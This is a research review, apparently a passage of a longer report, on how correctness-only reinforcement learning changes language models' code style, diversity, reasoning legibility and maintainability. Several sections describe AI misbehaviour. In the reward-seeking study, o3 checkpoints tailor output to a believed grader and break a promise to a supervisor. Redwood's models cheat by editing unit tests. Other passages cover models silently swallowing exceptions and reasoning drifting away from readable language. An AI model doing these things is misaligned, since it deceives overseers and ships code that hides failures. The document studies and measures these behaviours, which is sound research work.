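This also weakens the feedback loop in which common solutions become more common. A passing program earns credit only when the other *k* − 1 programs all fail. In these experiments *k* is 10, and the other nine all fail 63% of the time on a problem the model solves in 5% of attempts, but only 0.2% of the time on one it solves in half of them. The model soon stops learning from problems it can solve reliably, so its mix of solutions to them is less likely to narrow.

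With this kind of training, diversity rose in 66.9% of comparisons, with an average increase of 0.123 across all comparisons. It rose in 60.0% with PKPO, a related method that averages the credit over every possible subset of *k* programs in a larger group. Neither method rewards variety directly. In the simple version, a second correct program gets no credit even if it is completely different from the first.

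On TACO, Qwen3-8B's pass@1 was lower after the simple version of pass@k training (15.8%) than after correctness-only training (29.2%), although the pass@k runs also used smaller groups, of 10 programs instead of 32. Diversity was higher with pass@k training even among correct programs alone (0.377 versus 0.263), so the difference was not due only to failed programs, which can make a set look more diverse.

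### Penalising near-copies

Le Bronnec and colleagues also tried adding the diversity score itself to the reward. They again credited each program for its own effect on the score, so a program gained reward if it made its group more varied and lost reward if it mostly duplicated the others. The table compares this with correctness-only training for two of the models.

| Model and problems | Diversity, correctness only → with penalty | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
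|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 0.305 → 0.927 | 79.1% → 90.0% | 88.0% → 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TACO | 0.337 → 0.696 | 29.2% → 30.3% | 48.2% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, Code-Contest | 0.370 → 0.466 | 17.4% → 20.3% | 33.5% → 35.8% |
| Olmo3-7B, MBPP | 0.555 → 0.872 | 64.8% → 71.6% | 84.1% → 95.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, TACO | 0.426 → 0.549 | 26.3% → 26.0% | 45.5% → 46.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, Code-Contest | 0.465 → 0.495 | 14.5% → 14.3% | 29.0% → 30.1% |

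The penalty improved accuracy a great deal on the beginners' tasks and less on the competition problems, where Olmo3-7B's accuracy barely changed. So, at least on these problems, code can be correct without being uniform. Accuracy probably rose because a model that keeps trying the same approach never discovers others that would solve the problems it still fails.

The gains depended on keeping the correctness reward. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B for diversity alone, its programs became more varied but stopped working. Doubling the correctness-only model's sampling temperature, which makes its output more random, raised diversity on MBPP only from 0.297 to 0.417, compared with 0.822 for the model trained with the penalty.

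A diversity of 0.927 on MBPP is strangely high, because it means the average pair of solutions to a beginner's exercise is only 7% alike. The researchers found no sign that the model padded its answers to earn the reward, but there may not be that many natural ways to write such a short function.

### The same program every time

Much stronger concentration is possible. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems with many acceptable answers and software that recognises which answer a model has given. They measured the chance that two correct responses to the same problem give different answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, this chance fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five kinds of problem, with five runs of each. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems the model solved in more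 than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

For these Python problems, two programs count as different if they return different values, such as different divisors of the same number. A loop and a recursive function that return the same values count as one solution, so this is a poor measure of style. But the researchers also compared the text of the responses. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote almost eight different responses to a Python problem in eight attempts. After training with a variant of GRPO, it wrote exactly the same text, and therefore used the same style, in all eight attempts at each problem. This happened in all five runs.

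These five runs also give some evidence on whether separate runs agree. Their pass@8 on the Python problems averaged 33.8%, which is what four runs at 17.2% and one at 100% would average. Other results in the paper suggest that such a split is possible. Two runs with the standard settings ended at 17.2% and 100%, two repeats with the same settings both ended at 17.2%, and all 16 runs in a search over training settings ended at about 17%. Most runs therefore seem to have arrived at programs with the same weakness, while an occasional run produced much better ones. But matching scores don't prove that the programs matched, and a model this small may have had few options.

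The larger models in Le Bronnec and colleagues' study also had similar code diversity from one training run to the next. In five correctness-only runs of Qwen3-4B, diversity averaged 0.306 on MBPP, with a standard deviation of 0.024. On TACO it averaged 0.368, with a standard deviation of 0.049, and that standard deviation is about as large as the average effect of training across the study. But the researchers compared programs only within each run, so runs with the same diversity could still favour different ways of writing a program.

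### Reasoning that other models can't follow

Evidence that training runs can diverge comes from the text that models write before an answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language drift, in which a model's written reasoning moves away from ordinary human language. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. They used either a variant of GRPO that rewarded only correct final answers or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events, for a total of 30 runs.

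To measure drift, they tested how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-following models were given each fragment without the original question and predicted the final answer. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. If other models can follow the reasoning, their predictions should match more often as they are given more of it.

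| Model | Accuracy before → after reinforcement learning | Legibility to outside models | Legibility to other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% → 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 1% → 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 20% → 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The legibility figures summarise the difference between the two kinds of training over all the cut-off points. A negative figure means that reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. The drift was clear for Llama and Gemma and almost absent for Qwen. The pattern was similar when the researchers compared model copies with about the same accuracy.

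Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before training, the models usually answered the question, then invented another and answered that too, but the grader counted only the last answer. When Qwen gave more than one answer, its first was right 41% of the time, so it could make about two-thirds of its gain just by learning to stop there. They call this behaviour sharpening, because training draws out something the model can already do. Llama and Gemma rarely had a correct answer to stop at, so they had to learn more during training.

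This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three models and one set of problems, and Qwen differs from the other two models in more than arithmetic skill. Training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be a better test.

In the last column of the table, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. For both Llama and Gemma, runs trained with reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than runs trained by imitation. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction. The reasoning may instead have become harder for any reader to follow. Imitation also gives all five runs the same human solutions to copy, which should help them follow one another.

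The paper's examples of the trained Llama model's reasoning resemble one another. Many of the sentences begin with "The number of" or "The total", whereas the imitating model wrote shorter, more natural ones. In one example, the trained model calls the $100 price of grooming a dog the cost of the dog, but still gets the right answer. The paper doesn't specify whether the examples come from several runs. If they do, those runs share at least some habits.

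*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a clearer case of disagreement between runs. Three runs with the same accuracy-only reward produced models whose behaviour depended on their written reasoning to different degrees. The measured dependence differed from a control's by +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. The reward didn't measure this dependence, and whether it rose or fell changed with the random seed, so a single run would have given a misleading picture of the reward's effect.

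### What the theorems allow

Sullivan and Koller also prove three theorems about language drift. They measure drift as the KL divergence of the model from human writing. This divergence is infinite if there is anything a person might write that the model never would.

The first theorem is that rewarding only final answers sets no limit on drift. The proof uses a model that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the best answer. Mixing more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but the drift grows without limit. The second theorem is that drift under supervised fine-tuning is limited, as long as the model keeps fitting its examples at least as well as at the start. Since the examples are a fixed distance from human writing, a model that fits them can't drift arbitrarily far.

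The third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward. A perfect model never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so by this measure the perfect model has drifted infinitely far. That would be true even if it explained its reasoning in plain English, so the theorem isn't good evidence that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy.

These results transfer only partly to code. In the experiments, nothing executes the reasoning, so a model can fill it with nonsense if the right answer still follows. A program has to compile and pass its tests, and most nonsense would break it. The first theorem's argument still applies to the parts of a program that don't affect its behaviour, such as comments, variable names and unused functions, and to the choice among valid programs. A model that always used recursion would have drifted infinitely far by this measure, even if every program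 it wrote was ordinary, because it would never write the loops that some people would. So for code, unlimited drift by this measure could just mean extreme concentration on a normal style.

The theorems also describe what training permits, not what it usually does. Nothing in them implies that separate runs will choose different styles.

### The same regions of the model

Studies of which parameters training changes give some reason to expect separate runs to agree. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined five models that different developers had trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The runs used different data, including mathematics and code, and more than one algorithm. For each pair of runs, the researchers divided the number of parameters that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In the layer they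 report in detail, this overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60.

Some overlap would occur by chance. If two runs each changed a random 60% of the parameters, 36% would change in both runs and 84% in at least one, for an overlap of 0.43. The researchers calculated chance levels of 0.37 to 0.47 for the real runs, so the agreement was well above chance but far from complete. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, had found similar partial agreement between two runs that differed only in their random seed. About 60% of the parameters that one run changed had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

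Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the starting model causes this pattern. They rearranged the weights in certain layers without changing the model's outputs, then trained it again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the rearranged layers but stayed high in the others. They argue that each update is small and tends to avoid the weights that matter most to what the model already does, so the starting model's structure directs the changes towards the same places.

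Two runs could still learn different habits while changing the same parameters. The overlap measures only which parameters changed, not whether they went up or down, so one run could adjust them towards recursion and the other in the opposite direction, towards library functions. The five models also shared these regions even though some had trained on mathematics and others on code. The rearranged model started with the same behaviour as the original, so the location of an update can't be a simple guide to what the model is learning.

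The comparison with nilenso's model is even less direct, because nilenso trained only the parameters that LoRA adds. Zhu and colleagues suggest that LoRA can approximate the same kind of update, but they didn't measure whether separate LoRA runs agree.

More direct evidence that models can share a preference for particular solutions comes from *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026), in which 24 models each wrote 50 solutions to 1,000 competition problems. The most varied model scored 4.84 on an estimate of the number of distinct algorithms, compared with 14.27 for human programmers. Pooling the solutions of all 24 models added less variety than prompting a single model well, because the models tended to favour whichever approach was more popular among people. Using different problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that mixing answers from two commercial models gave slightly more variety than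 the average of the two alone. So models from different developers seem to share some preferences without agreeing completely. Neither comparison isolates reinforcement learning, but both fit the idea that popular patterns in the training data give every run a similar starting preference.

### What a repeat of the OCaml run would show

Suppose nilenso repeated its successful run five times, changing only the random seed, and then varied other parts of the experiment. The two lines of evidence suggest different results.

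| Change to the experiment | If each run drifts its own way | If the starting model sets the direction |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | One run favours recursive helpers, another folds or loops | Recursive helpers spread in nearly every run |
| New OCaml problems or a different algorithm | Habits vary about as much as they do between seeds | Recursive helpers usually spread again |
| New starting model | Runs disagree with one another again | A different habit may spread, but runs from the same model agree |

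The prediction from Sullivan and Koller depends on how new OCaml was to the model. If training mostly sharpened skills the model already had, there should be little drift and the runs should stay alike. OCaml was somewhat new to nilenso's starting model. Most of its programs didn't compile, but nilenso picked it partly because it knew OCaml's syntax better than similar models did. Sampling, say, 64 programs from the starting model for each problem that the trained model can solve would help to show how much it could already do. If those samples usually included a correct solution, then most of the improvement was probably sharpening, and the marked change in style that nilenso describes would count against a simple link between novelty and drift.

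The study of recurring update regions makes no prediction about recursion and supports the right-hand column only indirectly. The models' behaviour is better evidence. Zhao and colleagues' models converged on the same answer format under two algorithms, and most of d'Aliberti and colleagues' Python runs ended with almost the same score. It therefore seems more likely than not that most repeats would move towards explicit recursion, provided the starting model wrote it often enough or got it right more often than library calls. Smaller choices, such as how to name a helper, could easily differ from run to run, since chance in small groups matters most when nothing favours one option. An occasional run might also end up with a quite different style.

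Five repeats would be enough for a rough answer. If each run were equally likely to move towards recursion or away from it, all five would move towards it only about 3% of the time. Comparing programs from different runs with a structural measure like JPlag's would also help. If programs for the same problem were as similar across runs as within one run, the runs would have converged on the same style. If they were much less similar across runs, each run would have converged on a different style.

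## Could a model write in a style because it expects the grader to like it?

A capable model might come to expect its grader to favour a certain style, and write in that style, even if the real reward ignores it. The explanations so far don't require the model to have any information about grading, since a style can also spread because it goes with passing the tests, because it was already common, or by luck. For example, a model might wrongly expect extra reward for using a certain kind of loop. If programs with that loop pass as often as the alternatives, the reward wouldn't correct the mistake.

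*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studies this possibility under the name reward-seeking. It defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A belief here is any information that affects what the model writes. A model that earns high rewards through habit alone doesn't count as reward-seeking.

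One of their examples comes from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. The researchers chose this example by hand, and the prompt described the grader's preference explicitly. To find out how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect ordinary code, they needed a way to change those beliefs without mentioning a grader in the task.

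### Planting opposite preferences

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true. They first described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic code graders give higher scores to a certain style. A language model then expanded the description into about 4,600 news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents. The model under study learned from these by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. The documents never show an AI model adopting the rewarded style, because the model under study could then copy the example.

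The planted preferences concerned three features of Python code. The first was whether a program builds a list with a list comprehension, which fits on one line:

```python
squares = [n * n for n in numbers]
```

or with an explicit `for` loop:

```python
squares = []
for n in numbers:
    squares.append(n * n)
```

The second was whether text goes in single or double quotation marks. The third was error handling. Defensive code catches an error with `try` and `except` and returns a fallback value, while "offensive" code stops as soon as something is wrong. The researchers treat all three as neutral, although the two kinds of error handling behave differently on bad input.

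They compared four parties that might hold such preferences: the grader, users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law. EU law was the control, since a model has little reason to think about a fictional EU code regulation while programming.

In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and the results were hard to interpret. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must want the company to obey the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader rewards might assume that users want the same thing, and write that way for the users' sake.

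The researchers therefore planted opposite preferences in pairs. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A general tendency to use comprehensions would raise both shares and cancel out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, points out that the pairing also controls for the chance that just reading about comprehensions makes a model use them more.

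For the main results, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds. A feature's odds are the share with it divided by the share without it, and the gap is the difference between the logarithms of the two copies' odds. A rise from 50% to 60% therefore counts the same as one from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5. If the gap were measured in percentage points, a feature that a model already used nearly all the time would have little room to show an effect.

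### Four checkpoints of o3

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run in the o3 lineage. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Four parties make six pairs, and each pair needs two fine-tuned copies of the checkpoint for each of the three features. Each checkpoint therefore required 36 fine-tuned models, or 144 in all.

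Each model then attempted 14 sets of coding tasks. One set had short Python problems, and another had longer exercises that involved working with files. The other 12 combined code with a dilemma, such as whether to break a promise or falsify a report. For the style results, the researchers looked only at how the model wrote its code.

Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little and stayed near zero. The table gives the estimated probability that each gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

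| Tasks | Grader vs users | Grader vs leadership | Grader vs EU law | Users vs leadership | Users vs EU law | Leadership vs EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.129 | 0.430 | 0.092 |
| Coding with a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.961 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.079 | 0.485 | 0.527 |
| Longer exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 | 0.172 | 0.742 | 0.820 |
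| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.623 | 0.980 | 0.835 |

These figures measure confidence that a gap grew, not how much it grew. The gap between users and EU law very probably grew too (0.980), but by much less than the grader's gaps.

The growth was also uneven. The evidence is weak for the longer exercises, which are probably the closest to everyday programming. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that such tasks may provoke less reward-seeking, or that the model may recall the planted documents less often while doing them.

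In one of the short problems, a late checkpoint recalled in its written reasoning that graders reward single quotation marks, then used them for every piece of text. It didn't mention that OpenAI's leadership supposedly preferred double ones. In general, when the o3 models mentioned a planted preference in their reasoning, it was almost always the grader's. So the models may seldom have weighed both preferences and sided with the grader. Often they may have recalled only the grader's preference. We might expect that of a reward-seeking model, but it is weaker evidence than a deliberate choice against users would be.

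The effect extended beyond style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job. When the researchers planted the belief that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while the leadership demands honesty, the last checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the planted preferences were reversed. For the first checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

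### Could something else explain the growth?

Later checkpoints might follow the grader more because they are better at remembering or using the documents. When the researchers asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly. They also recalled the other party's preference well, with no consistent trend across checkpoints. But later checkpoints mentioned the documents more often while coding. Among the longest pieces of reasoning on ten of the dilemma tasks, the share that mentioned a planted preference rose from about 1% to 11%.

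To allow for this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only samples whose reasoning correctly recalled a planted preference. The grader's gaps still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. But this check used little data: it kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's samples on any of those ten tasks, and none on several. The trend also held among samples with reasoning of similar length, and when they measured the gaps in percentage points instead of log-odds.

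Another possibility is that later checkpoints found the documents about graders more believable than the rest. The researchers asked the first and last checkpoints to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20. The last checkpoint's ratings were slightly lower, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, with no sign that it rated the documents about graders more favorably than the others. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document may not reflect how much training on it changes the model's beliefs.

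They also consider whether the grader comes out ahead of users and EU law because it has more to do with programming. A model that becomes a better programmer might think more about everything related to code, including graders. They propose testing the grader against PEP 8, the official Python style guide, but haven't done so. The growth on tasks with moral dilemmas counts somewhat against this explanation, but those tasks still involve writing code. The PEP 8 test seems especially important for coding style because a model may follow a respected style guide without trying to please a grader.

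### Models with known motives

No one knows whether o3 is reward-seeking, so the researchers first checked the method on models whose motives they had chosen. They fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The training examples came from office-like tasks in which the parties disagreed about matters other than the three style features.

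On the short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, the model built to please the grader showed a gap of 81 percentage points in the grader's favour on list comprehensions. The user-pleasing model did less well elsewhere, leaning slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks when the grader and users disagreed. The researchers attribute this to the model, not the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and training had moved it towards users on all four sets. That is reasonable, but it means that a gap in the grader's favour doesn't prove that a model was trained to please the grader, so changes in the gap are more informative than its absolute size.

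Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied a second test. It had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, rewarding solutions that passed unit tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the unit tests.

| Model | Average gap in the grader's favour, before → after training | Gap over users alone |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 → 86 points | 29 → 83 points |
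| Kimi K2.5 | 2 → 15 points | 0 → 7 points |

These gaps are for list comprehensions on the short problems. This part of the study is closest to correctness-only training, since the reward depended on test results and not on comprehensions. After the training, both models were more inclined to write in whatever style they believed a grader preferred. But learning to cheat may have caused this, and the same reward might have had a smaller effect if the models couldn't have edited the tests.

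### A second method that disagrees

The researchers also stated the preferences in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training on documents. The first and last o3 checkpoints both favoured the grader again, but the gap wasn't consistently larger in the last one. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in higher-priority instructions, both gaps were larger in the first checkpoint.

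Højmark and colleagues blame the prompt method, because they think later checkpoints reason more about whether they are being tested and are somewhat worse at following instructions in general. The method does seem fragile. For a newer model, GPT-5.5, adding one line that hinted at a test turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it. But they also doubt the prompt results partly because these don't show the growth they expected, and they were testing whether that growth occurs. The disagreement is a reason to be less confident about the trend over training than the probabilities of 1.000 suggest. Another is that there was only one o3 run, and only one model was fine-tuned for each combination of checkpoint, feature and pair of preferences.

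### Planted preferences and natural habits

The study shows that some models will change their style to suit a grader if they come to believe it likes a particular style. It doesn't show that any naturally occurring coding style arose this way, because the study planted the preferences itself. For this to cause style drift in ordinary training, a model would also have to form such a belief without the documents and act on it more as training went on.

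Work at Anthropic comes closer to natural behaviour. Højmark and colleagues recount that researchers there found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Anthropic describes the effects as mostly superficial, with certain habits of style and presentation becoming less common. But the graders encouraged these habits, so they aren't examples of style drift under a reward that ignores style.

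If a model writes in a style because it expects the grader to like it, changing its beliefs about the grader should change the style, even without further reward. A habit that became common only because it appeared in code that passed should change much less. This test can mislead, because a model might have picked up recursion as a habit but still switch to loops when it believes the grader prefers them.

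nilenso's OCaml model probably didn't change its style to please an imagined grader. It has only 1.5 billion parameters and struggled to write valid OCaml before training. To write for an imagined grader, it would have to connect its task with grading, have some idea of what OCaml graders like, and apply that idea to its code. Højmark and colleagues expect models to represent graders, users and developers more clearly as they become more capable, but they tested no model nearly as small as nilenso's. The changes in the model's style also fit this explanation poorly. A model trying to impress an OCaml grader might well avoid mutation, but it would have little reason to replace `List.map` with a handwritten helper.

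An experiment could test the explanation in a larger model. Before correctness-only training, a researcher would train one copy on documents saying that OCaml graders prefer explicit recursion and users prefer library functions, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the copies' styles moved further apart during correctness-only training, their beliefs about the grader could be the cause. But the documents might also give the copies different styles from the start, and correctness-only training could widen that difference without any such beliefs. A second pair of copies, trained on documents that attribute the graders' preferences to EU law instead, would help distinguish these two causes, provided the researcher matched their starting styles to those of the first pair.

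## What does the drift do to readability and maintenance?

Readability is how easily a person can understand code. Maintainability is how easily developers can correct or extend it without breaking something else. Style drift could improve or damage either one without changing the model's test results.

Researchers may study readability and maintainability less than programmers would like. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, reviewed 109 papers on qualities of model-written code other than correctness. Security accounted for 33.6% of the papers, maintainability for 17.2% and readability for 12.9%. But practitioners at two industry workshops put maintainability and readability first. They warned that generated code could speed up the growth of technical debt, the future work that developers create by accepting poor code now.

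### How to measure readable code

SonarQube is a static analysis tool, meaning it inspects a program without running it. It lists likely bugs and security problems, finds duplicated code and calculates a cognitive complexity score. The score adds points for branches, loops and recursion, and more points when these are nested. It ignores names and comments. It also ignores whether stored values change as the program runs, so it would miss much of the benefit of avoiding mutation. SonarQube's warnings can be false alarms, so *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of warnings as an estimate of the effort needed to review a project's possible problems.

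Other tools try to predict human judgements. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) builds a readability score from features such as line length, naming, alignment and how unpredictable the text is. The best version agreed with human labels 77.5% of the time on 360 pieces of code that people had marked as readable or unreadable. The score can't take account of a particular project's conventions.

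Human reviewers can judge how readable and maintainable code is, but they disagree with one another. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes included 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, so a single rejection is weak evidence that the code is bad.

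Counting how many changes a company or project accepts in its everyday work is easier, but a high acceptance rate could come from either good code or hurried review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) at 224 organisations. People reviewed pull requests made with AI less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest.

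### A three-line function becomes nine lines

nilenso published no readability scores for its OCaml model, so any verdict on the new style has to come from looking at the code. This made-up function removes empty names from a list and puts the others in capitals:

```ocaml
let tidy names =
  List.filter (fun name -> name <> "") names
  |> List.map String.uppercase_ascii
```

The `|>` operator passes the filtered list on to `List.map`, which applies `String.uppercase_ascii` to each name. Written in the style that the trained model preferred, the function might look like this:

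```ocaml
let tidy names =
  let rec helper remaining result =
    match remaining with
    | [] -> List.rev result
    | name :: rest ->
      if name = "" then helper rest result
      else helper rest (String.uppercase_ascii name :: result)
  in
  helper names []
```

Both versions give the same answers. In the first, a reader who knows the two library functions can see at once that the code selects some names and then changes them. In the second, the reader has to work that out and check that the helper stops, moves on to the rest of the list each time, and returns the names in the right order.

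The order is easy to get wrong. The helper adds each name to the front of `result`, so it builds the list backwards and has to reverse it at the end. If a programmer forgot `List.rev`, the function would still compile, and it would pass any test with only one name. The library version doesn't need this step, and it would also get a better cognitive complexity score because it has no branches or recursion of its own.

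The helper does have one good feature, which is that it handles long lists safely. When a function calls another, the computer stores what it needs to resume the first function in an area of memory called the stack. A simpler recursive version might contain this line:

```ocaml
String.uppercase_ascii name :: helper rest
```

Here, each call has to wait for the next one to finish before it can attach its name to the result. A list of 100,000 names needs about 100,000 waiting calls, and a long enough list will exhaust the stack. The nine-line version is tail-recursive, so no call has to wait and the compiler can reuse the same stack space for each one. (The program still needs memory for the list itself.)

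The gain can be larger when a tail-recursive helper replaces the quadratic code that nilenso saw in the starting model. For example, a function might reverse a list by reversing everything after the first element and then attaching that element at the end. OCaml copies the existing list each time it attaches something to the end, so reversing a list of 10,000 elements this way means copying about 50 million elements. A helper that adds each element to the front instead needs only 10,000 steps.

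Whether a helper is an improvement depends on what it replaces. It is better than quadratic recursion, and often better than a loop with several changing values, because everything that changes is visible in the helper's inputs. It is usually worse than a short library call. Before OCaml 5.1, `List.map` was not tail-recursive, so a handwritten tail-recursive helper could handle longer lists, but that advantage has gone.

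A reader only has to learn `List.filter` once, whereas every handwritten helper is new and could contain a new mistake. In a large project, the trained model's habit of writing helpers instead of using the library would probably make working code somewhat harder to maintain. A beginner might still find the recursive version easier, because it spells out what happens to each element, and Ye and colleagues count unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries as a readability problem in model-written code. The decline in mutation is welcome, but imperative solutions were already rare in the starting model's output, so the benefit of removing them is smaller than the harm of avoiding the library.

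### Errors that disappear

In one of nilenso's examples, the starting model's program would have raised an error (an exception) with `failwith` on a bad item, but the trained model's program silently skipped it. People often complain that much larger models hide errors too. Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, wrote in a post on 9 October that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He suspected reinforcement learning was the cause and called for better rewards in cases of exceptions, though he said he didn't know what the labs were doing. One reply described models that insert fake values so that a function can never fail.

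This Python function, written for illustration, shows why programmers object:

```python
def stock_level(product):
    try:
        return inventory[product]["count"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the inventory stores the number under "quantity" instead of "count", every lookup fails and the function reports that every product has sold out. Without the `try` and `except`, the program would stop at the first lookup with an error naming the missing label, and a programmer could quickly fix the mistake. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) argues more generally that explicit errors prevent hard-to-diagnose failures later in the program and let the calling code decide how to respond.

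However, a test that checks the stock level of a sold-out product would expect 0, so this faulty function would pass it. Without the error handling, the same function would crash and fail. Catching an exception can therefore turn a failed test into a pass, and it seldom does the opposite, because most tests don't check that a program raises an error. The covariance rule thus predicts that correctness-only training will favour error handling that returns a default value.

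The effect could be slow. Suppose 40% of programs pass without error handling and another 10% fail only because of an exception. If the default value is right in a fifth of those cases, error handling raises the pass rate to 42%. In the simple retraining procedure described earlier, error handling with that advantage would grow from 30% of programs to 34% after four rounds and 53% after twenty. Tests that require an error on bad input would reduce or reverse the advantage.

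The argument is plausible, but there seem to be no published counts of exception handling in the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The closest observation, from nilenso, is mainly about how often a small model raised errors, not how often it caught them. A researcher could test the argument by taking programs that pass their tests, removing the code that catches exceptions, and rerunning the tests. If nearly all the programs still passed, the error handling had earned little reward and must have spread for some other reason.

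### Other reasons for defensive code

Commercial models go through several kinds of training, and most of them could encourage this habit. Training on human preferences is one possible cause, because raters may prefer code that looks careful or that doesn't crash when they try it, although direct evidence for this also seems to be lacking.

Common ideas of good code may also contribute. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the faults of model-written code with a short web program. One fault is that the program's database operations have no exception handling. That criticism is reasonable for that program, but a developer who used the same standard to select training data or to instruct a judging model would encourage models to catch exceptions, perhaps in places where they shouldn't.

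A model may also learn to write defensively before its own reinforcement learning begins, if developers train it on code that an older model wrote. He, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 114 papers on how faults in training data relate to faults in generated code. They found few that changed one property of the data while holding the rest of the system constant, so it is hard to tell how much of any habit comes from the data.

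A model might also write defensive code because a user or a company's standing instructions ask for robust code, or because it believes that its grader likes defensive code. Højmark and colleagues planted such beliefs using invented documents, including a coding standard that requires `try` and `except` in AI-assisted code. One of the standard's reasons, that Python can run with its `assert` checks switched off, is true. A model could find similar advice in real programming guides.

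Karpathy's observation fits all of these explanations. Comparing a model just before and just after its reinforcement learning would rule out some of them, because both versions would have the same earlier training and instructions.

### What happens in real projects

Studies of AI-written code in everyday use also can't establish whether correctness-only training causes readability and maintenance problems. None of them isolates that training, and the people using the models changed how they worked at the same time. The studies do show how these problems appear in practice and whether passing tests is enough to avoid them.

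He, Miller and colleagues studied 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They compared changes in these projects with changes in 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using Cursor. In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. SonarQube warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Duplicated code rose by an estimated 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

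Part of the increase in complexity comes from writing more code, but the increase remained significant after the researchers accounted for how quickly each project was growing. Projects with more warnings and complexity also added less code later. The comparison is limited because the researchers identified adopters by the Cursor settings files in their code, which show that someone tried the tool but not how much they used it. Some comparison projects may also have used other AI tools, and today's models are much stronger than those of early 2025.

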